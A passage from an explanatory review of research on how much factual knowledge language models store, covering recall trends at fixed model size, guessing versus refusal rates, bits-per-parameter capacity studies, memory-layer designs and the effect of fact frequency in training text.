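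This was the study's most robust finding. Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the analysis while allowing for differences between developers and between model families, leaving out the open reference models, and scoring with and without the floor at zero. The change was never more than 0.4 points a month in either direction. The choice of questions probably didn't hide an upward trend. Li's larger reference models are also mostly newer, so selecting questions they answered correctly should, if anything, have favoured newer models.

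Other tests give very different results:

| Test | Open models | Variation explained by size (R²) | Change at a fixed size (points a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's questions | 93 | 0.91 | +0.09 |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.90 | +0.03 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | +0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.69 | +0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.52 | +1.99 |

Among models of the same size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by about 24 points a year, while scores on the two tests of plain factual recall hardly changed. Li concludes that better training can give a model of a given size more reasoning ability but not more factual knowledge, because no one can use general principles to work out facts such as the year a town was founded.

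Broader measures of progress don't isolate factual knowledge in this way. Jared Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) shows that the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models, their error in predicting text, has fallen over time. That trend doesn't hold model size fixed, so it can't separate the effect of better training methods from that of larger models. Most tests of general capability also require little factual recall. The main index in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* has nine tests, mostly of office work, coding and science, and only AA-Omniscience is mainly about recalling facts.

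Better methods could also raise factual accuracy without showing up in Li's time trend, because Li compares models with the same number of parameters, whereas algorithmic progress usually means achieving more with the same amount of computation. For example, mixture-of-experts designs let developers add parameters without adding much computation per token. This counts as algorithmic progress, and the models may know more facts as a result, but in Li's analysis the gain appears as an effect of size.

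The flat trend also reflects only what developers have done so far, and they may be able to do better. Further training on names and dates raised T5-11B's score by almost 9 points without adding parameters. But developers who care more about coding and mathematics have little reason to train small models on obscure facts, such as the founding dates of little-known museums. Newer models may also decline to answer more often, which would lower their scores and could hide some progress.

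### Knowing and guessing

By mid-2026, the best closed models could answer most of Li's questions without looking anything up. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 83.4% and Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5%. Gemini 3-series models scored slightly higher, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had helped to select the questions, so their scores aren't comparable. On the seventh tier, the strongest models scored only 22% to 28%, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses.

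Accuracy doesn't reveal what a model does when it lacks the answer. It can say so, or it can guess. If c, w and r are the shares of questions it answers correctly, answers wrongly and refuses, then

accuracy = c

guessing rate = w / (w + r)

The guessing rate covers only the questions that the model didn't get right. Two models that each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly have the same accuracy, but if one answers the remaining 40 wrongly and the other declines them all, their guessing rates are 100% and 0%. Developers often call this figure the hallucination rate. A low value doesn't mean that a model knows a lot, since a model that refused every question would have a guessing rate of zero.

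Li found that models differed widely in how often they guessed on the three hardest tiers. GPT-4.1 guessed on 98% to 99% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, while the small versions of GPT-5 guessed on 3% to 4%. Anthropic's Claude models averaged 11%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than GPT-4.1 but guessed on about 10% of the questions it missed, so good recall doesn't require frequent guessing.

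The two measures are still not fully independent, because a cautious model may decline questions that it could have answered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On Li's line, a drop that large corresponds to a model about 22 times smaller. But refusals on the fifth tier rose from 15% to 85% of questions, so the newer model was probably just less willing to answer. The refusals alone don't show how many of the answers it had stored.

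The penalty for wrong answers affects which model appears more knowledgeable, even though the models' answers stay the same. Without a penalty, GPT-4.1's score corresponds to 2.2 trillion parameters and that of the more cautious Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.5 trillion. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, both scores correspond to 1.2 trillion. With a two-point penalty, Opus 4.7's score corresponds to 1.5 trillion and GPT-4.1's to 1.3 trillion.

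## How many facts can a parameter hold?

Larger models answer more factual questions on Li's test, but their scores don't measure how much they have stored. Nobody knows how much information a web-sized collection of text contains, so several teams have trained models on invented facts, whose information content they can calculate exactly.

### Counting knowledge in bits

One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. Choosing among M equally likely options takes log₂ M bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, applied this measure to invented people, whose attributes they drew at random from fixed lists:

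| Attribute | Equally likely options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 | 16.0 |
| City of birth | 200 | 7.6 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Major | 100 | 6.6 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.0 |
| Name, if there are a million people | 160 million possible names | 7.3 |
| Total | | about 55 |

The biographies also mention the city where each person works, but this is always the employer's home city, so it adds no information.

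Names take only about log₂(160 million / 1 million) ≈ 7.3 bits per person, because the model has to store which million of the 160 million possible names belong to someone, but not the order of the people. Storing the names in a particular order would take 27 bits per person, the number needed to pick one name out of 160 million.

The facts about a million people therefore take up about 55 million bits, or 7 megabytes. If a parameter can hold 2 bits, a model needs about 27 million parameters to store them all.

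### Why there must be a limit

Suppose each parameter is an 8-bit number. A model with P parameters then has 2^(8P) possible settings, and each setting produces one set of answers. If the facts contain B bits, there are 2^B equally likely versions of the dataset, and a model that can learn any of them needs a different setting for each one. So 8P must be at least B, and no such model can store more than 8 bits per parameter.

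The argument works only for random facts. If the dataset were known in advance, a designer could write it into the program that runs the model, and the model would then need no parameters.

Allen-Zhu and Li extended the argument to models that have learned the facts imperfectly. They define the capacity ratio, or bits per parameter, of a model trained on N people as

R = [N log₂(N₀ / e^(p₁)) + N log₂(S₀ / e^(p₂))] / P

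N₀ is the number of possible names and S₀ is the number of possible combinations of attributes. The model's average prediction error is p₁ for a whole name and p₂ for a person's attributes, both measured as the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Errors on the rest of the sentence don't count. If the model knows every attribute, p₂ is zero and each person contributes the full 47.6 bits for attributes. If it knows everything except which of two universities each person attended, p₂ is ln 2 and each person contributes exactly one bit less.

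The counting argument gives a maximum but doesn't show that a real network can come near it. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) proves that one block of a transformer, the standard design for language models, can store F facts in a number of parameters proportional to F log F. This is the best possible growth rate, but the proof doesn't determine the constant of proportionality.

### Two bits per parameter

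Allen-Zhu and Li trained models similar to GPT-2, with 1 million to 500 million parameters, only on biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people. They used 50 sentence templates for each attribute and shuffled the sentences, so the models hardly ever saw the same biography text twice.

After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter and none stored more than 2.3. The ratio hardly depended on whether a model was deep and narrow or shallow and wide. Models whose datasets required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter learned almost everything in them.

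To check that the models could also use these facts to answer questions, they fine-tuned each model on questions about half of the people and then asked it about the other half. The number of people whose facts the model could supply was close to the number it had memorised, except in models right at the limit, where it was lower by a factor of about 1.2.

The 2-bit figure holds under good conditions. The table converts the paper's other results into the number of parameters needed to store facts about a million people. These conversions are rough because the paper gives most of the losses as rounded factors.

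| Condition | Bits per parameter | Parameters for a million people |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures | 2 | 27 million |
| The same, rounded to 8-bit numbers | 2 | 27 million |
| The same, rounded to 4-bit numbers | 0.7 | 78 million |
| 1,000 exposures, 32 experts per layer | 1.5 | 36 million |
| 100 exposures | 1 | 55 million |
| 1,000 exposures, 7/8 of the text useless | 0.8 | 71 million |
| 300 exposures, 7/8 of the text useless | 0.3 | 165 million |
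| 100 exposures, 7/8 of the text useless | 0.05 | 1.1 billion |
| The same, with the useful text marked | 0.5 | 110 million |

Useless text reduced capacity by far the most. This text was biographies of 100 million other people, each appearing so rarely that the model learned almost nothing about them. Adding it cut the capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures, even though the model saw the useful biographies as often as before. Extra text about only 1,000 people, repeated many times, did not reduce capacity.

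Putting a special symbol in front of every useful biography recovered most of the loss. The model wasn't told what the symbol meant, but it apparently learned that text following the symbol was worth memorising. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that developers could get the same effect by putting the domain name, such as wikipedia.org, at the start of each web page.

Architecture mattered mostly when training was short. At 100 exposures, designs like those of the Llama and Mistral models stored up to 1.3 times less than GPT-2, but at 1,000 exposures they stored as much. Removing all the feed-forward layers, where many researchers believe facts are stored, reduced capacity by more than a third after 100 exposures but made no difference after 1,000.

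### Rounding and experts

Developers often save memory by rounding a trained model's parameters to fewer bits, which is called quantization. Allen-Zhu and Li trained with 16-bit numbers and found that rounding to 8 bits afterwards lost almost no knowledge. An 8-bit parameter can therefore hold about a quarter of its theoretical maximum. Rounding to 4 bits halves the memory again but loses about two thirds of the knowledge. A 4-bit model would therefore need about 39 megabytes for the million people, compared with 27 for an 8-bit model. They used only one rounding method, and training a model with the rounding in place might work better.

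A model's writing may not show that it has lost knowledge. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that small, heavily quantized models still use rare words that they can no longer define. A mixture-of-experts model did better than its few active parameters would suggest, which the paper tentatively attributes to its larger total parameter count.

The biographies provide a cleaner test of whether inactive experts store facts. Allen-Zhu and Li replaced each feed-forward layer with 32 small experts. For a model of width d, a layer then has 4d² parameters for attention and 64d² for the experts, but a token passes through only one expert, with 2d² parameters. The ratio of total to active parameters is

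(4d² + 64d²) / (4d² + 2d²) ≈ 11.3

The mixture-of-experts model's capacity was lower than that of an ordinary model of the same total size by a factor of 1.3 after 1,000 exposures and 1.5 after 100. If only active parameters could hold facts, the factor would have been about 11. This agrees with Li's finding that total parameters predict factual accuracy better than active ones do, and here both designs were trained on the same text. *MoRE* (2026) describes a variant that fits more expert parameters into the same computation per token and memorises more entries of an artificial phone book than a standard mixture-of-experts model.

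### Why another team measured 3.6 bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure by training on pure noise. Each of their sequences had 64 tokens, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token therefore carried 11 bits and a sequence 704. They worked out how many bits it would take to write down the dataset with the trained model's help, and counted the saving as memorised:

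memorised bits = N × 64 × log₂ 2,048 − (bits still needed with the model's help)

For each model, this amount rose with the number of sequences N and then levelled off, at about 3.6 bits per parameter for models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added precision went unused.

Several differences from the biographies could explain the gap. Every token in a random sequence counts towards the total, whereas only the names and attributes count in a biography, even though the model also has to learn the English sentences around them. A model trained on noise only has to continue a sequence it has seen, while the biography model has to connect a name with an employer whatever order the sentences come in.

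Training was also much longer. One model, with 6.9 million parameters, could store about 25 million bits, or 36,000 sequences. A run covered about 2 billion sequences, so a model trained on a dataset of 36,000 would have seen each one more than 50,000 times. On the largest dataset, it would have seen each sequence about 250 times, and Morris and colleagues report that a model of similar size had stored only about 55% of its usual maximum when training stopped.

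The number of bits stored per parameter isn't universal, even for random data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) follows the same method with random labels and its own family of small transformers, and gets 0.78 bits per parameter. Capacity again grows almost linearly with the number of parameters, which is the only result all of these studies share.

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with web text. As long as the dataset fitted within a model's capacity, the model memorised individual passages. Once there was more text than it could hold, it stored less about each passage and began to predict unseen text better, presumably because general patterns take less space to store. Today's models train on far more text than they could memorise. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 could hold 29 billion bits, but it trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 520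 tokens for every bit of capacity.

### The size of Wikidata

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, used real facts, mainly from a table of 10 million companies, such as (company, legal representative, name). They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts it could learn with at least 95% of the answers exactly right. This test is stricter than the other two methods, which both count partial knowledge.

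Capacity grew linearly with model size. It also grew with the number of passes through the data, according to

C = C* − α × exp(−β × passes)

where C* is the limit for a given model and α and β are fitted constants. Models came close to the limit after about 1,000 passes. With fewer than about 35, they could hardly meet the 95% standard for any number of facts.

From a similar experiment on Wikidata, they estimated that a model would need a trillion parameters, not counting the table that turns words into numbers, to memorise all 15 billion of its facts in 100 passes. That is about 67 parameters per fact. Each invented person had six independent attributes, which together held 47.6 bits. At 1 bit per parameter, the rate for 100 exposures, each attribute needs about 8 parameters. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because a Wikidata answer can be any of millions of people or places,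 which takes more bits to store than one of 300 universities, and the 95% standard also requires more parameters.

The estimate is very uncertain. The largest model in the study had 308 million parameters outside the word table (0.5 billion in total), and the estimate assumes that the fitted line still holds at more than 3,000 times that number. A model with a trillion parameters is now feasible, since the largest open model in Li's comparison has 1.6 trillion, but showing a model each of 15 billion facts 100 times would be harder.

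Lu and colleagues also found that their models wasted space on redundant facts. Once a model had learned who represents a company, learning which company that person represents took as much space as learning an unrelated fact. The same was true of facts that could be derived from others by subtraction, such as the difference between two companies' longitudes. Only closely matched attributes of the same company, such as its type and the code for that type, shared space. If this holds for real models, counting only the independent facts in a text underestimates how many parameters are needed to store all its facts.

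### Does capacity grow faster than size?

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, dispute the linear relationship. They argue that earlier teams stopped training too early and tuned too few settings. Their own models saw each fact up to 40,000 times, and an automated search looked for the best training settings. The facts were random triples, such as (Paris, capital_of, France), with three facts per subject. For each of 11 dataset sizes, from 45 to 49,920 facts, they looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn every fact perfectly. The width d, which is the number of values the model uses to represent each token, followed

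d = 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

The width therefore grew only logarithmically with the number of facts. The transformer layer's parameter count grows roughly with the square of the width, so it also grew far more slowly than the number of facts. Basareh and colleagues conclude that language models may be able to hold substantially more knowledge than earlier estimates suggest.

The largest dataset shows why this doesn't follow. It has 16,640 possible answers, so each fact takes log₂ 16,640 ≈ 14 bits and all 49,920 facts take about 700,000 bits. The transformer layer has 4,617 parameters. To hold all the facts, it would have to store about 150 bits per parameter, which is impossible with 16-bit or 32-bit numbers.

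The rest of the information has to be in the embedding table, which gives every person, place or relation its own row of d numbers. Here d is 19, and the table has 16,643 × 19 ≈ 316,000 parameters, or 99% of the model. The total is then

700,000 / (316,000 + 4,617) ≈ 2.2 bits per parameter

Basareh and colleagues did this calculation themselves and got 2.04 to 2.19 bits for the six largest datasets, with signs of levelling off. That is almost the same as for the biographies, despite 40 times as many exposures.

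In a real model, the embedding table can't grow with the number of facts, because the vocabulary is fixed and most names consist of several tokens. One of their side experiments comes closer to this situation by keeping the number of facts at 9,216 but reducing the number of entities from 9,216 to 144, with more facts about each. The embedding table shrank and the transformer layer had to grow to make up for it, so the required width rose from 6 to about 46. By the same arithmetic, the model with 9,216 entities stores 2.2 bits per parameter and the one with 144 stores 1.8.

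Their results do cast doubt on how much space redundant facts waste. Datasets in which half the facts were mirror images of the other half needed narrower models than random datasets did, after the full search for training settings. This advantage vanished when only the learning rate and batch size were tuned. The waste Lu and colleagues measured could therefore partly result from how they trained their models.

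### Adding memory without adding computation

If facts need parameters but little calculation, a model could keep them in a large table and look up only a few entries at a time. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) introduced an efficient way to do this. A 12-layer model with one such table outperformed an ordinary 24-layer model and ran twice as fast.

Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, built much larger tables. Each entry has a key and a value, and both are parameters that the model learns in training. For each token, the memory layer computes a query q, finds the k keys that match it best, and returns a weighted average of their values:

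s = softmax(K_I q),  y = s V_I

Here K_I and V_I are the keys and values of the chosen entries, and softmax turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1. Comparing q with every key would be slow, so each key consists of two halves from separate lists. With 1,024 halves in each list, the model can address about a million entries after 2,048 comparisons.

"Memory Layers at Scale" replaced up to three feed-forward layers with memory layers that share one table. Except for Llama 2, the models below were trained on a trillion tokens and use about the same computation per token. Llama 2 was trained on twice as much text, with ten times as much computation. PEER, a related design, looks up tiny expert networks. The TriviaQA scores are F1.

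| Model | Total parameters | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.3 billion | 7.8 | 32.6 |
| Mixture-of-experts | 3.5 billion | 8.1 | 31.5 |
| PEER | 3.6 billion | 12.3 | 42.5 |
| With memory | 3.4 billion | 13.7 | 42.9 |
| With memory | 9.8 billion | 14.4 | 51.2 |
| With memory | 35.6 billion | 20.1 | 58.7 |
| With memory | 138.7 billion | 20.8 | 62.1 |
| Llama 2 (ordinary) | 7 billion | 25.1 | 64.0 |

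Lookup memory clearly raises factual accuracy at equal computation. The smallest table added 10 points on TriviaQA and the largest nearly 30.

But parameters in the table improve accuracy less than ordinary ones. A model with 1.4 billion parameters, 373 million of them ordinary and the rest in a table, scored 28.1 on TriviaQA, while the ordinary 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 32.6. Llama 2 scored higher than the largest memory model despite having a twentieth as many parameters, though it was trained on more text, which may explain some of the difference. Adding memory also helped a larger base model less. After a trillion tokens of training, adding 64 billion memory parameters to an 8-billion-parameter model raised its TriviaQA score from 63.6 to 68.2.

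The mixture-of-experts model did no better than the ordinary one on TriviaQA, which is surprising given how well experts stored the biographies. It had only four experts per layer, and Berges and colleagues assigned tokens to experts differently in training and in testing, which may have held it back. DeepSeek's models don't show the same weakness. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, trained four models on the same 262 billion tokens, with the same 3.8 billion active parameters:

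| Model | Total parameters | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.1 billion | 33.0 | 15.1 |
| Mixture-of-experts | 26.7 billion | 48.8 | 19.2 |
| Experts and Engram | 26.7 billion | 50.7 | 19.4 |
| Experts and larger Engram | 39.5 billion | 51.8 | 21.2 |

With Engram, a language model uses the last two or three tokens of the text, such as the end of "Princess of Wales", to find an entry in a lookup table. The model then compares the entry with the context and gives it little weight if the two don't fit. Because the tokens alone determine which entry the model needs, the computer can fetch it in advance from cheap ordinary memory. A table with 100 billion parameters slowed the model by less than 3%.

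With total size and computation both equal, moving 5.7 billion parameters from experts to Engram added 1.9 points on TriviaQA and 0.2 on PopQA. Going from the ordinary model to the mixture-of-experts model had added 15.8 and 4.1 points. Most of the factual gain therefore came from having more parameters of any kind, and little from keeping them in a lookup table. Engram helped more on some reasoning tests, such as BIG-Bench Hard, where it added 5 points.

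When Cheng and colleagues switched off the table in the trained model, it kept 29% of its performance on TriviaQA and 93% on a reading-comprehension test. They infer that the model keeps its facts mainly in the table. But the model had also learned to rely on the table to recognise names, and a model that can't recognise "Princess of Wales" will fail to answer questions about her even if it stores the answers elsewhere.

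### From random facts to real models

Measurements on random facts put capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter, so a model with a billion parameters can't hold 15 billion independent facts, even if each is a single yes or no. Better training could change that only by raising the number of bits per parameter. This fits Li's finding that newer models hold hardly more facts than older models of the same size.

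Capacity figures can't explain why a particular model misses a particular question. At 2 bits per parameter, Kirstain and colleagues' 800-million-parameter T5 model had room for thousands of times as much information as the answers to all the TriviaQA test questions contain, yet it scored below 18. The capacity figure doesn't show whether the model had filled its space with other facts or had plenty of space left but too few exposures to the facts it missed.

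Bits also don't translate directly into real facts. Real attributes are partly predictable, as when a surname suggests a nationality, and a model can store such facts in fewer bits than random ones. But a real model also needs parameters for grammar, reasoning and several languages. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 14 billion bits, the capacity of a 7-billion-parameter model, would exceed all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. That estimate depends on their belief that 20.5 billion words of such text contain less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word, a figure they did not measure.

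Some direct evidence suggests that models can store far fewer facts than they have room for. Berges and colleagues' ordinary 8-billion-parameter model scored 51.7 on TriviaQA after 200 billion tokens and 63.6 after a trillion. Llama 3.1, with the same architecture and a similar mix of text, scored 70.4 after 15 trillion. Part of the rise may reflect a better understanding of the questions, but the number of parameters stayed the same, so the model at 200 billion tokens probably had room for more facts.

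## Is it the parameters or the text they were trained on?

A model's parameters start out as random numbers, so even a very large model stores no facts before training. The training text determines which facts the model is exposed to and how often, and the number of parameters limits how much it can store. Developers usually increase the number of parameters and the amount of text together, so the best evidence about their separate effects comes from changing the text while keeping the model the same, and from comparing a model's accuracy on common and rare facts.

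### Training on text without names

In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues trained pairs of models with the same design on the same documents. One model in each pair learned from the ordinary text. The other learned from a version in which a program had replaced the names of people, places, organisations and products with placeholders. "Barack Obama was born in" became something like "PERSON74 was born in", and the same person could have a different placeholder in the next document. A model can learn grammar from such text and follow who did what within a document, but it can't link facts to names.

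These are the closed-book accuracies after training on about 2.5 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia:

| Parameters | LAMA, ordinary text | LAMA, names removed | SQuAD, ordinary text | SQuAD, names removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 12.5 | 0.7 | 11.2 | 0.4 |
| 360 million | 20.8 | 1.2 | 18.6 | 0.9 |
| 1.7 billion | 34.7 | 3.9 | 33.4 | 1.8 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 3.8 | 39.7 | 1.9 |

Among models trained on ordinary text, accuracy rose steeply with size. The 3-billion-parameter model trained on text without names scored 3.8 on LAMA, less than a third of the score of a model about a twentieth its size trained on ordinary text. The larger model had still learned language. When the researchers supplied a relevant text with each LAMA question, it scored 49.8, slightly more than the 46.8 of its counterpart trained on ordinary text.

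The low scores are partly a result of the test's design. Cohen and colleagues also replaced the names in the test questions, and a question about where PERSON74 was born can't be answered. Their paper lists the same average score for a version of the test with real names, but its discussion of that version covers only the other tasks. All the models were also trained on the benchmarks' own training questions, so the ordinary models may have learned some of their answers from those.

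A more informative experiment varied the share of names removed. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's average closed-book accuracy was 34.1 with no names removed, 20.9 with half removed, 9.0 with three quarters removed and 2.9 with all removed. Removing half the mentions at random would leave both names intact in only a quarter of the sentences that link two names, yet the model kept about 60% of its accuracy. This is probably because the text states most of the tested facts several times, so some statements survive.

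The content of the training text also mattered more than the amount. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 34.7 on LAMA after training on 2.5 billion tokens of encyclopedia and news text, but 27.3 after 10 billion tokens from a broader mixture of web pages, books and other sources. Even after 20 billion tokens of the mixture, it scored only 33.8. LAMA draws many of its facts from Wikipedia, which made up most of the smaller collection.

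### Counting the documents behind an answer

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) measured how often the pretraining text supports each answer. They ran a program over 2.1 terabytes of text to record which people, places and things each document mentions. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", for example, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

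A document can mention both Dante and Florence without stating where Dante was born, so the count of matching documents is rough. Kandpal and colleagues read one matching document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

Even so, the counts predicted accuracy well. BLOOM is a family of open models, all trained on a collection called ROOTS. The largest, with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of the TriviaQA questions that had around 10 matching documents and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000. Size also mattered, and a small model can miss facts that the text repeats very often. On questions with more than 100,000 matching documents, the largest model was over four times as accurate as the smallest, which has 560 million parameters.

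Questions about rare facts do not seem to be harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues found that human annotators who had the relevant Wikipedia page were most accurate on the Natural Questions items with the fewest matching documents, where models were least accurate. Whether the two names appeared together also mattered. Among questions with fewer than five matching documents, the number of documents mentioning just one of the names, such as only Dante or only Florence, did not predict whether a model answered correctly.

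*NanoKnow* provides a stricter count for the nanochat models, whose pretraining text is entirely public. For each question, a search engine retrieved up to 100 documents from that text, a program kept those containing the answer, and a language model checked whether the passage really answered the question. This method found support for 66.2% of the test questions in Natural Questions. A nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters answered 19.6% of the supported questions but only 0.8% of the unsupported ones. The pretraining text consists of educational web pages, and many of the unsupported questions concern popular culture, such as who plays a character in a soap opera.

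Accuracy on supported questions was more than twice as high for those with more than 50 supporting documents as for those with 1 to 5. The exception was the smallest model, with 561 million parameters, which did no better on common answers than on rare ones. *NanoKnow* attributes this to the model's limited capacity to memorise. But the smallest models answered fewer than 3% of the Natural Questions items even when given a passage containing the answer, so they probably couldn't answer questions at all. Cohen and colleagues' 360-million-parameter model, which scored 20.8 on LAMA, shows that a smaller network can store and produce facts.

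### Deleting the documents

The correlation between document count and accuracy could have some other cause, so Kandpal and colleagues tested the effect of removing documents. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, the web text used to train T5. They then chose 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on), deleted every document that matched those questions and trained a new model on the rest.

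The new model did much worse than the original on questions that originally had many matching documents. The two models differed little on questions that originally had few, because the original model had answered hardly any of those either.

However, the deletions removed about 30% of C4, and the new model trained for 30% fewer steps, so it was somewhat weaker overall. Kandpal and colleagues scored only questions whose documents they had deleted. Scores on questions whose documents remained would have shown how much of the drop came from this weakening. Still, a model with 30% less training would hardly lose most of its knowledge of common facts. Cohen and colleagues' experiment supports the same conclusion and avoids this problem, because their paired models trained on the same number of tokens.

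### Putting size and frequency into one formula

Size and frequency both affect accuracy, and Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) measured them together in *Predictable Confabulations*. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from climate change, with about 1.2 million publications in the OpenAlex catalogue, to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service scored each reference on whether it existed and whether its title, authors, year and journal were right. A language model then scored its relevance, and the researchers multiplied the two scores to get a quality score between 0 and 1.

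For 16 ordinary models (not mixtures of experts) of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, they fitted an S-shaped curve:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19),  σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of publications on the topic, a stand-in for how often the topic appears in training text. The formula gives these predictions:

| Parameters | 100 publications | 10,000 publications | 1 million publications |
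|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 70 billion | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| 405 billion | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

Model size alone explains 42% of the variation in quality, and frequency explains another 18%. The remaining 40% includes differences in training. Two models of the same size could differ by as much as 0.23 in quality.

In this formula, a tenfold increase in parameters has the same effect as a roughly 1,600-fold increase in publications (1.48 / 0.46 ≈ 3.2 tenfold increases). This is weak evidence that text matters much less than size, because the number of publications on a topic is a poor measure of how often a particular fact appears in a model's training text. New papers mostly add new facts to learn, and many never mention the older papers that a model might cite. The models could also choose which references to give, so even on a large topic they needed to have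 learned only the most famous works.

Smith and colleagues explain the curve in terms of signal and interference. A network has to store far more facts than it has independent dimensions, so the directions that represent different facts overlap. Reading out fact i gives its own signal plus a contribution from every other fact:

r_i = ⟨v_i, v_i⟩ + Σ_(j≠i) ⟨v_i, v_j⟩

Here v_i is the vector for fact i, and the angle brackets again measure overlap. In N dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√N. The model recalls a fact if its signal s, which grows with the number f of times the fact appears in training, exceeds this interference:

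s(f) > 1/√N

With 10,000 dimensions, the signal would have to exceed about 0.01. With a million, 0.001 would be enough, so the larger network could recall facts whose signal is ten times weaker. More parameters lower this threshold for every fact, and mentioning a particular fact more often in the training text strengthens its signal.

If this is right, larger models should store rarer facts in addition to the common ones. The references support this. The correct references from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters had a median of 2,419 citations, while those from the 405-billion-parameter version had 806. Very small models mostly filled in a template. Of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, eight were to Robert Dahl's 1971 book *Polyarchy*, with different years.

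Many explanations would predict an S-shaped curve, so the evidence doesn't favour this one over the others, and Smith and colleagues offer it to motivate the formula, not to derive it. They also couldn't inspect the models' training text. Smith co-founded the service that checked the references, but the other four researchers tested its accuracy. Its results matched the human reviewers' judgements in 94.4% of cases, and all of its errors were real papers that it failed to confirm.

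### How large would a model have to be?

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to answer rare questions well through size alone. They plotted the BLOOM models' accuracy on the questions in Natural Questions with fewer than 100 matching documents against the logarithm of model size. The points lay close to a straight line (R² = 0.98). Extending the line to the accuracy of people, or of a strong system with access to documents, gave more than one quintillion (10¹⁸) parameters. The paper's introduction mentions one quadrillion, a thousand times fewer. Lines for other models and datasets gave different sizes, all enormous.

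One quintillion parameters is more than five million times the size of the largest BLOOM model, so the estimate depends on the line staying straight far beyond the data. It also assumes that the training text stays the same, because all the BLOOM models were trained on ROOTS and the line therefore shows only the effect of adding parameters.

When the estimate of one quintillion parameters was made, the largest models were trained on hundreds of billions of tokens. Developers have since used much more text, training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. Open models now have up to 1.6 trillion parameters, about 600,000 times fewer than the estimate, yet in Li's test they recalled facts as obscure as the founding date of Eliot, Maine. This suggests that models can learn many obscure facts with far fewer than a quintillion parameters, but Li's test has no document counts, so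 it can't directly show that the estimate was wrong.

The more recent estimate by Smith and colleagues is much lower. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. They estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rare topic, though the rounded constants in their formula give 33 trillion. Naming ten papers on a subject is a different task from answering a search query, so the two estimates don't contradict each other. But the gap between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ shows that such extrapolations deserve little trust.

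Kandpal and colleagues doubted that more text would help much either. BLOOM's accuracy rose by about 30 points for a thousandfold increase in matching documents, or 10 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, five times as much text would add only 7 points. More varied text seemed unlikely to help, because different collections covered the same facts. When the researchers ranked the TriviaQA questions by number of matching documents, the rankings from any two collections had correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

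Later models fit that rate surprisingly well. The 8-billion-parameter models that Berges and colleagues compared gained 18.7 points on TriviaQA when the training text grew 75-fold, or 10 points per tenfold increase. GPT-3 gained 13.7 points over a similar range of scores when it grew from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters and the amount of text stayed fixed, or 12 points per tenfold increase. On this rough comparison, a tenfold increase in text raises scores about as much as a tenfold increase in parameters.

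Training compute grows roughly in proportion to both the number of parameters and the amount of text, so developers with a fixed compute budget have to trade one against the other. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) reports that the best balance depends on the skill. All the datasets of knowledge questions in the study were "capacity-hungry", favouring more parameters and less text, while all the programming datasets favoured more text. Increasing the share of factual text in the training data improved the models' predictions on nearly all the knowledge datasets and shifted the best balance further towards parameters.

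### When facts compete with other text

Model size and training text also interact. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed biographies of invented people, like those Allen-Zhu and Li used, into ordinary web text. They trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and varied r, the share of the text made up of biographies.

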